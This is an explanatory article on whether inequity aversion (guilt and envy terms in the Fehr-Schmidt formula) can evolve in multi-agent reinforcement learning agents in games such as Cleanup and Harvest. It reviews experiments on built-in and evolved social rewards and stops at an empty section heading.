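# Can aversion to inequity evolve in reinforcement learning agents?

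## The question and the concepts it rests on

Inequity aversion is a preference that lowers an agent's utility when its payoff differs from others'. Economists proposed it to explain why people in experiments turn down unfair offers and give away money they could keep. Computer scientists later borrowed it for reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) penalised such agents for earning less or more than their co-players. Groups of these agents cooperated better in two simulated social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The researchers wrote the penalty in by hand. They mentioned the hypothesis that evolution favoured fairness in humans, but left open whether "emergent inequity-aversion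 can be obtained by evolving reinforcement learning agents".

The question has only a partial answer so far. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved a reward term that depended on co-players' earnings. Agents cooperated when all players shared one evolved reward or when cooperators played mostly with other cooperators, but they cooperated little when each agent's reward evolved separately and co-players were drawn at random. The preference that evolved was not clearly inequity aversion. Researchers who want inequity-averse agents still set the strength of that preference themselves, as in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) and *Fairness over Equality* (2026).

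### Reward, learning and selection

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor between 0 and 1. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a world with several such agents as a Markov game, and as mixed-motive when each agent has its own reward and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. This set-up contains no rule about fairness, so an agent that learns to clean, share or punish does so because those actions led to higher reward during training.

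That reward can have two parts. The extrinsic reward comes from the environment, for instance 1 for each apple the agent eats. The agent's own reward function adds the intrinsic reward. Suppose an agent is well ahead of its co-players and eats one more apple. The environment gives it 1, an intrinsic penalty for being ahead subtracts 0.3, and the agent learns from the total of 0.7. Over many episodes, it will probably eat apples a little less often than an agent without the penalty.

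Fitness determines which agents or reward functions get copied. Wang and colleagues computed it as the apples that players had collected minus the fines they had paid or suffered. They excluded intrinsic reward, so the 0.3 does not count toward fitness. Their system changes on two timescales. Within a lifetime, the policy changes quickly through learning while the intrinsic reward stays fixed. Across generations, the reward function changes as selection copies the parameters of the more successful ones and mutation alters the copies.

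The two processes also weight later rewards differently. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, a learning agent values an apple 100 steps away at about 0.37 of an immediate one, and an apple 500 steps away at less than 0.01. Fitness was based on the undiscounted total over an episode of 1,000 steps. An inherited reward could in principle offset some of the agent's discounting by immediately penalizing actions whose harm comes much later.

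Even so, a preference that lowers its bearer's payoff needs an explanation. If two agents are identical except that one has a penalty for being ahead, that agent ends up with one apple fewer each time the penalty leads it to leave an apple for someone else, and selection depends on how many apples each agent collects. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, describes this as a dual payoff structure, in which subjective utility guides an agent's choices but only the material consequences of those choices determine how fast its type spreads.

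So selection can favor the penalty only if it has indirect benefits. Co-players may treat the agent better because of it, or the agent may learn better with it, as the discounting example suggests. Agents may also mostly meet others with the same reward function, who then get the uneaten apples. Random matching, where co-players are drawn from the population regardless of type, rules out this last possibility, and Wang and colleagues start from the standard prediction that individually inherited reward weights will then not lead to altruism. Some models do solve the puzzle. In Torsell's, inequity-averse learners displace selfish ones once any of them are present.

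### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave inequity aversion the form that Hughes and colleagues adopted. If n players earn payoffs x₁ to xₙ, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of player i, and α sets how much that hurts. This is disadvantageous inequity aversion, often called envy. The second adds up how far player i is ahead of others, with strength β. This is advantageous inequity aversion, often called guilt. For a software agent the two nicknames are only shorthand for two terms in a sum. Dividing by n − 1 stops the comparisons from swamping a player's own payoff as the group grows.

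Three players who earn 10, 6 and 2 show how it works.

| Payoff | Total shortfall | Total lead | Utility | Utility if α = 1 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 10 − 6β | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 − 2α − 2β | 3 |
| 2 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 0 | 2 − 6α | −4 |

Fehr and Schmidt call the preference self-centred because a player does not care about inequality between other players. If the other two players evened out their payoffs to 4 and 4, the top earner's total lead would still be 12 and its utility would still be 7.

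It also would not give one unit to the poorest player, because the payoffs would become 9, 6 and 3, leaving the giver with 9 − 0.5 × 4.5, or 6.75, which is less than 7. The gift is worthwhile only when β exceeds 2/3. With two players the threshold is 1/2, so Fehr and Schmidt interpret β = 0.5 to mean that a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. With five players, the number in Cleanup and Harvest, the threshold rises to 4/5 for a player who leads all the others. The same β thus supports fewer one-to-one gifts in a larger group. In a two-player game, an envious player with α = 4 who is behind will give up one dollar if that costs the other player 1.25 dollars.

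Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no greater than α, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. Someone with a negative β would enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist, but leave them out because they hardly affect the equilibria of the experiments in question. These assumptions are about human beings, and an evolving reward function has no such limits unless its designer imposes them. An experiment on evolution would therefore have to test whether selection keeps β positive.

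The formula applies to final payoffs, but learning agents in a Markov game receive rewards at different moments. Hughes and colleagues therefore apply it to a decaying running total of each player's rewards and let every agent observe everyone's total. The formula also equates fairness with equality. Fehr and Schmidt defend this for the laboratory, where subjects enter as equals and know nothing about each other. But the formula still compares only the agents' rewards in a game where one works while another eats.

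### How inequity aversion differs from its neighbours

Many preferences other than inequity aversion can make an agent share or punish. One way to separate them is by how the agent's utility changes when a co-player gains a little and the agent's own payoff stays the same. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, sort the main types by the sign of that change when the agent is ahead of the co-player and when it is behind. The table adds reciprocity and concern for the group's total payoff to their types.

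| Preference | Co-player gains while one is ahead | Co-player gains while one is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | + | − |
| Altruism | + | + |
| Spite | − | − |
| Concern for the group total | + | + |
| Reciprocity | depends on how the co-player has behaved | depends on how the co-player has behaved |

Among the preferences that depend on payoffs alone, only inequity aversion can make another player's gain either raise or lower an agent's utility, depending on which of them has more. This comparison is made separately with each other player. In the example above, the player with 6 gains 0.25 in utility when the player with 2 earns one more unit, but loses 0.5 when the player with 10 does. An observer would take that player for an altruist after seeing it only with poorer players, and might call it spiteful after seeing it only with richer ones.

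Altruism and concern for the group total have the same signs, so telling them apart requires measuring how much of its own reward an agent will give up for a co-player's gain. An agent that wants the largest total will give up 1 unit whenever a co-player gains more than 1, whoever is ahead. How much an altruist will give up for the same gain depends on how strong its altruism is.

Reciprocity depends on how the other player has already behaved. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin model it by reducing the weight a person puts on the other player's payoff once that player has misbehaved. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Envy and retaliation would both lead people to reject a stingy offer, so a rejection alone isn't enough to tell which motive was at work.

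Economists still dispute how much human behaviour inequity aversion explains. Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants and concluded that the role of inequality reduction "has been exaggerated". In one of their tasks, half the subjects gave up 25 units so that another person would receive 750 instead of 400, although this left them far behind. Fehr and Charness, who took opposite sides in this dispute, report newer evidence that is more favourable to the idea. A meta-analysis of 41 articles puts the average α at about 0.53 and the average β at about 0.33. A standard test classes 7 to 12 per cent of people in student samples as inequity-averse, compared with 23 to 68 per cent in broad population samples, so differences in who took part may explain much of the disagreement. Because of this dispute, one cannot simply argue that evolving agents should acquire inequity aversion because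 humans evolved and have it.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in two grid-world games, which Wang and colleagues also used to study evolution. In each game, five players move around a two-dimensional map, and each player sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells. A player who eats an apple receives a reward of 1. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field at a rate that depends on how much waste is in a separate body of water. Waste keeps building up, and apple growth falls linearly with it until, at a certain level, no apples grow. Each episode starts just beyond that level, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that leaves the field to clean gives up apples it could have eaten there, while those who stay collect most of the apples its work produces. Each player therefore does best if the others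 clean, but if every player leaves the cleaning to others, no apples grow. Economists call this a public goods dilemma.

Harvest is a commons dilemma in which players are tempted to take too many apples. An apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. An empty spot with three or more apples within two cells regrows with probability 0.05 per step. With one apple nearby the probability is 0.005, and with none it is zero, so a patch that players strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. The player who takes the last apple in a patch benefits immediately, but everyone later loses the apples that would have grown there.

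To check that these games are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues compared the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors for each possible number of cooperators. Their definition requires that mutual cooperation pay better than both mutual defection and cooperating among defectors. An individual must also be tempted to defect when few others cooperate, which they call fear, when many do, which they call greed, or both. Nobody can work out the cooperative and defecting policies for such games on paper, so the researchers trained them in altered versions. In Harvest they prevented some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, which forced those agents to cooperate. In Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced those agents to free-ride. The resulting payoffs met the definition in both games.

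Both games also give every player a fining beam. A hit takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss takes nothing. No player earns anything directly by fining, and each hit lowers the group's total by 51, so a selfish agent has a reason to use the beam only if the fine changes how others behave later. Envy adds a more immediate reason. Under the two-player version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula, an agent that trails by 49 or more gains utility from a hit if α exceeds 1/49, or about 0.02. Guilt adds no such reason, since fining someone who is already behind widens the gap. Fines are part of the extrinsic reward, so both the 1 and the 50 count towards fitness. An agent that fines greedy neighbours out of envy therefore directly loses, with each hit, some of the fitness that decides whether its reward function gets copied.

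## What inequity aversion does when it is built into learning agents

Selection can favour inequity aversion only through its effects on behaviour, and the clearest evidence of those effects comes from agents designed to have it. Hughes and colleagues gave some learning agents guilt or envy and compared them with selfish agents in the same games. Guilt led agents to clean in Cleanup, while envy kept the apples growing in Harvest by leading agents to issue fines. The results depended heavily on how many agents had the preference and how quickly the penalty arrived.

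### Carrying the formula into a game played over time

Hughes and colleagues apply the Fehr-Schmidt formula to decaying running totals, because a comparison of single steps would make whoever had just eaten look rich. They update player j's total, eⱼ, at every step t:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the player's extrinsic reward at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how fast old rewards fade. Agent i then learns from

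uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

where N, the number of players, is 5. Because the comparison uses running totals, an agent pays for the same lead again at every step until the lead fades or the others catch up. Suppose the totals keep 97 per cent of their value from one step to the next. An agent that gets one apple ahead of everyone then pays β on the first step, 0.97β on the next, and about 33β altogether if nobody else eats.

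For this reason, α = 5 and β = 0.05, which gave the strongest results of the values the researchers tried, aren't comparable to the human estimates of about 0.53 and 0.33, which apply to final payoffs. In the example, a β of 0.05 adds up to a penalty of about 1.7 before discounting, more than the apple was worth. An α of 5 penalizes the agent even more heavily. If the group is level and one co-player eats an apple, an envious agent loses 5/4, or 1.25, on that step alone.

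### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The agents trained in groups of five, each learning separately with a standard algorithm called A3C. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in either game.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples without spending its earnings on fines. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to how directly cleaning relieves guilt. An agent that is ahead can shrink its lead fastest by making more apples grow for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error. But the improvement required guilty agents to make up a large part of the group. Envy did not help in this game, because an envious agent can fine the players who are eating, but its fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

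Harvest gave nearly the opposite result. Giving all five agents guilt helped only slightly. Agents in Harvest need to leave apples unpicked, but how far ahead an agent is depends on which apples happen to be nearby, which changes quickly, so guilt is a noisy guide to when to hold back. Envy helped far more, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined players when and where they took too many apples, so the others learned to hold back.

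Fines from policing wasted a large part of the group's gains, since each hit removed 51 from the group's total. The group ate many more apples than a selfish group, but its collective return, which subtracts fines, rose by much less.

### Why the penalty has to come early

To find out why the preference helped, Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward. Delayed guilt no longer improved the results in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. So for the preference to help, an agent has to lose reward for being ahead or behind soon after the behaviour that caused the loss.

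Reinforcement learners have trouble linking an action to an outcome hundreds of steps later, which is called the temporal credit assignment problem. In both games, defecting brings an immediate reward but does its harm much later. Guilt penalizes defectors early, because they start earning more than the others as soon as they defect. Envy does so indirectly, by giving cooperators a reason to fine defectors immediately.

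Hughes and colleagues make this argument precise with a simple model of the short term in a large group. A cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, which is larger, however many others cooperate, since the benefits of cooperation have not arrived yet. If a fraction p of the group cooperates, the average payoff is pc + (1 − p)d, and a defector is ahead of it by p(d − c). Guilt of strength β changes the payoffs that agents learn from to

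cooperator: c

defector: d − βp(d − c)

Cooperation is now the better choice when βp exceeds 1, which requires a β above 1 and more than 1/β of the group already cooperating. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out a β that high for people, but in the short term an agent needs one to leave an apple uneaten, because it gives up the apple before anyone else has gained. The running totals can avoid the need for such a high β because they apply the penalty repeatedly, so a β of 0.05 can have as much effect as a much larger one-off penalty.

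For envy, the model assumes that fines fall mostly on defectors. Cooperators trail the average by (1 − p)(d − c), which lowers their own subjective payoff and also leads them to fine. If k is the weight of this effect on a cooperator and K the larger weight on a defector, the payoffs become

cooperator: c − k(1 − p)(d − c)

defector: d − K(1 − p)(d − c)

Cooperation is now the better choice when (K − k)(1 − p) exceeds 1, so it is favored when cooperators are rare. With K − k = 2, for instance, cooperating is better as long as fewer than half the group cooperates, whereas with a guilt of β = 2 it is better only once more than half do.

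This fits the difference between the games. According to Hughes and colleagues, agents in Cleanup start out with several cooperators among them, so guilt can keep cooperation going. In Harvest, agents first learn to grab apples, which gives envious agents somebody to fine. The weak point is that the model takes as given which agents get fined. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that keeping away from a policing agent may itself mean eating less, and that policing agents avoid hitting one another for fear of retaliation.

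### What selection would make of guilt and envy

Fitness leaves out the guilt term, so in the short term a defector still earns d and a cooperator c, whatever the value of β. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and note that cooperation needed a group in which every agent had the guilt term. This is a problem for evolution mainly at the start, because if the first guilty agent in a selfish population cleaned at all, it would clean alone while four others ate the apples.

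It is less clear what would happen once guilt was common. If four guilty agents keep cleaning after a selfish one joins them, the newcomer eats without cleaning and its reward function spreads. If the cleaning breaks down, the newcomer earns less along with everyone else, and guilt might persist. The results for whole groups do not settle which would happen, because that requires comparing the individual earnings of selfish and guilty agents in the same group.

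Envy can get started more easily, because a single envious agent can change how a whole group behaves. Fining defectors lowers their fitness but also the envious agent's own, while players who hold back without fining anyone get the extra apples without that loss. Envy therefore benefits the agent only if its own share of those apples is worth more than the reward it loses by fining. The benefit also depends on which agents selection compares. Each fine reduces the target's reward by 50, which helps the envious agent if it competes only with the other four players in its episode. In a large population, one rival's loss of 50 hardly changes the envious agent's standing.

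### Equality-seeking agents in a larger population

Evolution needs a population, but Hughes and colleagues trained fixed groups. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents and drew five of them for each episode. Each agent had a social value orientation, a preference for a certain ratio between the average reward of others and its own. The angle θ, whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, represents this ratio. A target of 0° is a preference for all the reward going to the agent, 45° for equal shares, and 90° for all of it going to others. Each agent learns from its extrinsic reward minus w · |θ_target − θ|, where w sets the strength of the preference.

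The 45° agent closely resembles the inequity-averse one, and it failed in Cleanup. Populations of only 45° agents had a mean collective return of 1.1, compared with −9.9 for selfish populations and 563.8 for altruistic ones at 90°. A group that earns nothing has no inequality to remove, which may partly explain the failure. The result casts some doubt on how well guilt works when partners keep changing. However, McKee and colleagues chose w by testing only altruistic populations, and a different value might have suited the 45° agents better.

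In the uniformly altruistic populations, most agents worked for others while a few collected the reward. Their equality score in Cleanup was 0.41, where 1 means equal earnings. Mixed populations with an average target of 75° did best in that game, with a collective return of 1,938.5 and an equality score of 0.87. In HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, the uniformly altruistic populations collected more in total than the mixed ones, but their earnings were far less equal.

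McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population for each game and found that agents with higher targets tended to earn less relative to their co-players. In Cleanup, each extra degree in the target went with about 2.1 extra degrees in the angle the agent actually got. If selection copied agents according to their own earnings, it would probably lower the average target and so undo the generosity that made these populations productive. McKee and colleagues suggest using evolutionary methods to find the best mix of orientations for a game, but individual selection might not maintain the mix that is best for the population.

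### Agents that estimate what others earn

All these agents received a record of everyone's rewards, but Mohamed and colleagues withheld it from theirs. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applied that model to its co-players' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. This matches what they earned if everyone gets the same reward for the same events. The agents still needed access to one another's observations and actions during training.

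Mohamed and colleagues also added an estimate of what a co-player is about to earn. The running totals count only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples will soon grow for it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, had already replaced past rewards with expected future ones. Their agents combined altruism with a preference for equality. In Cleanup and Harvest, they collected more reward than inequity-averse agents and shared it more evenly.

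The new agents played three games: Escape Room, Cleanup with five players, and Commons Harvest (a relative of Harvest) with seven players. In Escape Room, some players must each lose 1 point to pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10 each. The table gives average collective returns over eight training runs, with the lowest earner's return in brackets. The benevolent agents in the last row gain whenever the others' average rises.

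| Agents | Escape Room | Cleanup | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Inequity-averse, told others' rewards | 17 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, estimating, with look-ahead | 17 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |
| Benevolent, told others' rewards | 17 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |

In Cleanup, the estimating agents each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The benevolent group produced more, but its poorest member got nothing. Adding the look-ahead roughly doubled the estimating agents' collective return, so it probably explains more of their success than the estimates do. Without the look-ahead, agents with exact information and a high β stopped eating altogether, apparently because any agent that ate seemed much better off than the cleaners.

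In Commons Harvest, the informed agents' group total averaged −1,935. Only fines can push a total that low, so these agents must have been firing at one another on a large scale. This seems to conflict with the earlier success of envy in Harvest, but the group size and learning algorithm had changed, and the runs varied enormously, with a 95 per cent interval of ±4,576 around the average. Still, the result suggests that envy can lead to a harmful exchange of fines as easily as to useful policing. The estimating agents avoided this, probably because tuning had given them a weaker α, but they barely outperformed selfish ones.

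The look-ahead also failed when agents saw only the 15 by 15 cells around them, the view that Hughes and colleagues had used. With this view, the estimating agents earned nothing in Cleanup, although their reward estimates remained accurate. Informed agents earned 573 without the look-ahead and nothing with it. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the look-ahead was inaccurate for parts of the map that an agent had never seen, so agents reacted to inequities that did not exist.

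Accurate information about rewards can mislead too. *Fairness over Equality* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner gets five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays loyal, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. By the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the partner is ahead and should feel guilty despite being betrayed. The proposed remedy is to measure each agent's reward against its own best and worst outcomes before comparing the agents.

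Mohamed and colleagues tuned α and β separately for each game, scoring whole groups by what they produced. For the informed agents, this gave α = 0 and β = 1 in Escape Room, and α = 0 and β = 0.03 in three-player Cleanup. The tuning kept guilt (β) and dropped envy (α), even though no agent had to compete with its own group to be copied.

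## How a reward function can be inherited and selected

Engineers usually write an artificial agent's reward function, whereas biologists ultimately attribute an animal's rewards to evolution, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out. Rewards can also evolve in software. A program draws several reward functions, for instance one with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, and an agent learns with each one for a lifetime. The program then computes each agent's fitness, leaving out the intrinsic reward. It copies the reward functions with the highest fitness, changes the copies slightly, say from β = 0.1 to β = 0.12, and repeats the process with them.

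### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined what such a search is looking for. The optimal reward function r* is

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with M drawn from P and h from ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here A is a learning agent and R is the set of reward functions it could have. M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, and h is the history of everything that happens when the agent learns in M with reward function r. F(h) is the fitness of that history, E is the average over environments and histories, and "arg max" picks the reward function for which this average is highest. The definition does not depend on any particular evolutionary process. Singh and colleagues searched by trying thousands of reward functions, and evolution is another way to search.

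The set of candidate reward functions, R, includes fitness itself, which in Cleanup would mean rewarding an agent only for apples and fines. The optimal reward therefore does at least as well as fitness on average, and may do better. A designer can also choose a reward directly instead of searching for one. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), for example, proposes rewarding an agent for every related genotype alive, in proportion to genetic similarity. The designer then supplies any concern for relatives, so such a system cannot show whether selection would have produced it.

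Singh and colleagues illustrated the difference with an agent that lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, all those that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 per step, and some rewards led agents to avoid thirst so much that they ate too seldom. Food and water changed places from one lifetime to the next, so each agent had to learn the route between them, but avoiding thirst helped in every lifetime, so the reward function could encode that. An inherited β could work in the same way, with agents inheriting the penalty for being ahead and learning to clean.

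*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which the agent had to find worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward, which put most of its weight on actions the agent had not taken recently, the agent ate about 409. The learner planned as if it could see everything relevant, so when rewarded only for eating, it expected food where it had found some before and got stuck, while the reward for novelty kept it searching.

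So a reward other than fitness helps because it makes up for the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying how many steps ahead an agent could plan. They used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm from anywhere. With eight steps of planning, the agent could always work out how to reach the worm, and no other reward improved on fitness. With no planning, the agent acted randomly whatever its reward. With planning depths in between, the best reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

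This limits one possible explanation for inequity aversion, that guilt helps by offsetting an agent's discounting of the future. If that were its only benefit, guilt should become less useful as agents get better at foreseeing the consequences of greed. It would also help only with damage to the greedy agent itself, because harm to others does not lower that agent's fitness.

The equation also assumes that P stays the same during the search. In a social dilemma, an agent's environment includes its co-players, so P changes as their reward functions evolve. A reward function that does well among selfish agents may do badly among guilty ones, so there may be no single r* for a population to reach.

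### Rewards that evolved through birth and death

Singh and colleagues ranked reward functions from outside, but Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let births and deaths do the selecting. Their population of roughly 100 to 200 agents moved around a two-dimensional world. Each agent had a store of energy, which rose by 1 with each piece of food and fell with time and movement. An agent had to eat at least once every 500 to 1,000 steps to keep its energy up. Agents with more energy were less likely to die and more likely to have a child. The child took 40 per cent of its parent's energy and inherited its reward function, with random changes to the two weights:

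reward = w_food · food eaten + 0.01 · w_act · size of movement

Only the weights passed from parent to child. Each newborn started with a random neural network and had to learn to find food during its own life.

All weights began close to zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weights were almost all positive in each of five runs, and most exceeded 4. The movement weight became slightly negative in three runs, as expected given that movement uses energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns explore before they have found any food, although it makes experienced foragers waste energy.

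The result depended on how hard food was to find. In a smaller world with denser food, food weights stayed only slightly positive and movement weights showed no clear trend. Almost nothing evolved when food always grew near the centre, probably because where an agent was born mattered more than what it learned. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, food weights again became positive, and movement weights were mostly negative in all five runs.

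Less important rewards evolved less predictably. When Kanagawa and Doya added a poor food worth only 0.2 units of energy, its weight ended up anywhere from negative to positive. With a poisonous food that reduced energy, the weight was positive in most runs, but agents still survived because they valued normal food more. The same could happen to α and β if they have little effect on survival, so a positive β in a few runs would be weak evidence that selection favoured guilt. Kanagawa and Doya also let the weights change at random for 100 or 1,000 steps to see what mutation does without selection. A claim that guilt evolved would need a similar comparison.

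The agents competed for food, but their rewards did not depend on one another. A follow-up, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), added weights for being close to prey and to predators. In most of the five runs under standard conditions, prey evolved a positive reward for seeing other prey. In one run, two lineages coexisted for millions of steps. Prey in one lineage formed larger groups, while those in the other stayed more isolated and turned away from predators more sharply. When food was scarcer, prey evolved a more negative reward for seeing other prey.

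A reward that depends on other agents can therefore evolve even when each agent inherits its own reward function. But if grouping protects the agent that joins the group, this reward benefits that agent directly, which guilt does not. This reward also depends on where other agents are, while inequity aversion depends on what they earn.

### What the inherited part can express

Whether inequity aversion can evolve also depends on how the reward function is encoded. The encoding could be two numbers, a network that takes in everyone's rewards, a program, or a network that takes in raw observations. The table compares these four encodings for five players.

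| Encoding | Inherited numbers | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 2 | The exact Fehr-Schmidt formula, and altruism or spite if the signs can change |
| Network with two hinge units | 14 | A comparison with the others' average, or any weighted sum of rewards |
| Network with eight hinge units | 56 | The exact formula and many other rules |
| Program | Varies | Any rule that can be written in code |
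| Network over raw observations | 675 weights into a single unit | Rules about anything in view |

If α and β can each be negative, they can represent other preferences besides inequity aversion. A positive β with a negative α amounts to altruism, and the opposite signs amount to spite. With five players, β = 0.8 and α = −0.8 make an agent value every player's payoff equally, including its own. Selection could therefore choose among quite different preferences, but all of them would be based on comparing final payoffs or running totals with the same formula.

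A small network fixes less in advance about how rewards are compared. Each hinge unit multiplies every player's reward by an inherited weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The Fehr-Schmidt formula contains the same operation, written as max(…, 0), and uses it twice for each co-player, once for being behind and once for being ahead. With four co-players, translating the formula directly into a network takes eight hinge units.

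Six units are enough, because max(−z, 0) = max(z, 0) − z, where z is a co-player's reward minus the agent's. Four units can compute the hinges max(z, 0), and two more can compute the sum of the differences z. Two units in total are too few, because the formula has four bends, one wherever the agent's reward equals a co-player's, and each unit can supply only one bend.

Two units that treat all co-players alike can therefore only compare an agent's reward with the others' average. In the earlier example with payoffs of 10, 6 and 2, this gives the richest and poorest players the same penalties as the Fehr-Schmidt formula. But the other two players average 6, so the middle player would get no penalty, while the formula subtracts 2α + 2β. Wang and colleagues evolved a network with two hidden units. It could represent concern for the group's total exactly, because that involves no bends, but inequity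 aversion only roughly.

Adding units would remove this limit, but selection would then have to tune 56 numbers based on noisy differences in earnings. The network could also learn different rules for co-players in different input positions, and those differences would be meaningless if players took the positions at random.

Reward functions written as programs can express conditions that a small network cannot easily represent, such as "feel no guilt towards players who never clean". Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) searched for reward functions by evolving programs in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. Language models now write the mutations. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model combines components of the two best-performing reward programs and makes controlled changes. A model trained on human writing may introduce ideas about fairness, so a fair program would need careful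 interpretation.

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) used a language model in two roles, a planner that chose parents and described the change to make, and a coder that wrote the program. This produced more varied behaviour than a version without the planner. A reward program survived only if the policy trained on it scored higher on that reward than any other policy in the population and also beat random behaviour. The test used no outside measure of fitness, so a guilt program could survive even if its agent went hungry, provided that no other policy satisfied the program better. The method can therefore generate many preferences, but it does not test whether a costly one would spread through its effect on earnings.

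The raw-observation encoding would leave the most for evolution to discover. In Cleanup, the agent's 15 by 15 view has three colour channels, or 675 input values. A network would have to recognise other players, notice who eats, and remember it long enough to compare earnings. It would miss players outside the view. Inequity aversion would be more surprising if it evolved from this encoding than from α and β, but failure would be weak evidence that it can't evolve, since the search might never have found the comparison.

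### What offspring inherit from their parents' learning

Offspring may inherit behaviour as well as a reward function. Biologists call the inheritance of what parents learned Lamarckian. Wang and colleagues used Lamarckian inheritance, so an agent that copied a more successful agent's reward function also copied its trained policy. Kanagawa and Doya's newborn agents inherited only a reward function.

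Whether offspring inherit a trained policy along with the reward function affects what fitness measures. Suppose a guilty agent has learned to clean, and a mutation sets its offspring's β to 0. An agent trained from scratch with that reward would probably never learn to clean. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the offspring cleans at first and gains the advantage of being selfish only after further training changes its policy. In the opposite case, the guilty offspring of a selfish agent keeps eating apples at first, so its guilt lowers its fitness only later. A reward function can also spread because it was copied along with a good policy.

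Wang and colleagues waited 4 million steps, about 4,000 episodes, before letting evolution act, so that the new settings had time to show their effects. They also averaged fitness over many episodes, giving each new one a weight of 0.001. After 4,000 episodes, earlier ones count for less than 2 per cent of the score. This makes the fitness estimate much more reliable, but the policy may still retain behaviour learned before the mutation.

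If all agents are born without skills, it is easier to attribute their success to the reward. This takes more computing time, because every generation has to learn everything again. Early mistakes also affect fitness, so selection favours rewards that help beginners, which may be why a reward for movement evolved in some of Kanagawa and Doya's runs. If guilt helps agents learn to cooperate sooner, it should have a larger advantage among agents born without skills than among those that inherit the ability to cooperate.

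Learned behaviour can also be inherited while the reward stays fixed. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), each agent normally starts with a copy of an inherited table of action values and updates it from experience. When an agent has a child, the program updates the parent's values and then computes the change to pass on. The designers fixed the reward, which is based on energy, birth and death. Such a population could pass on sharing as a habit, at least for a time, without any agent inheriting a preference for fairness.

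## The experiment that evolved social rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

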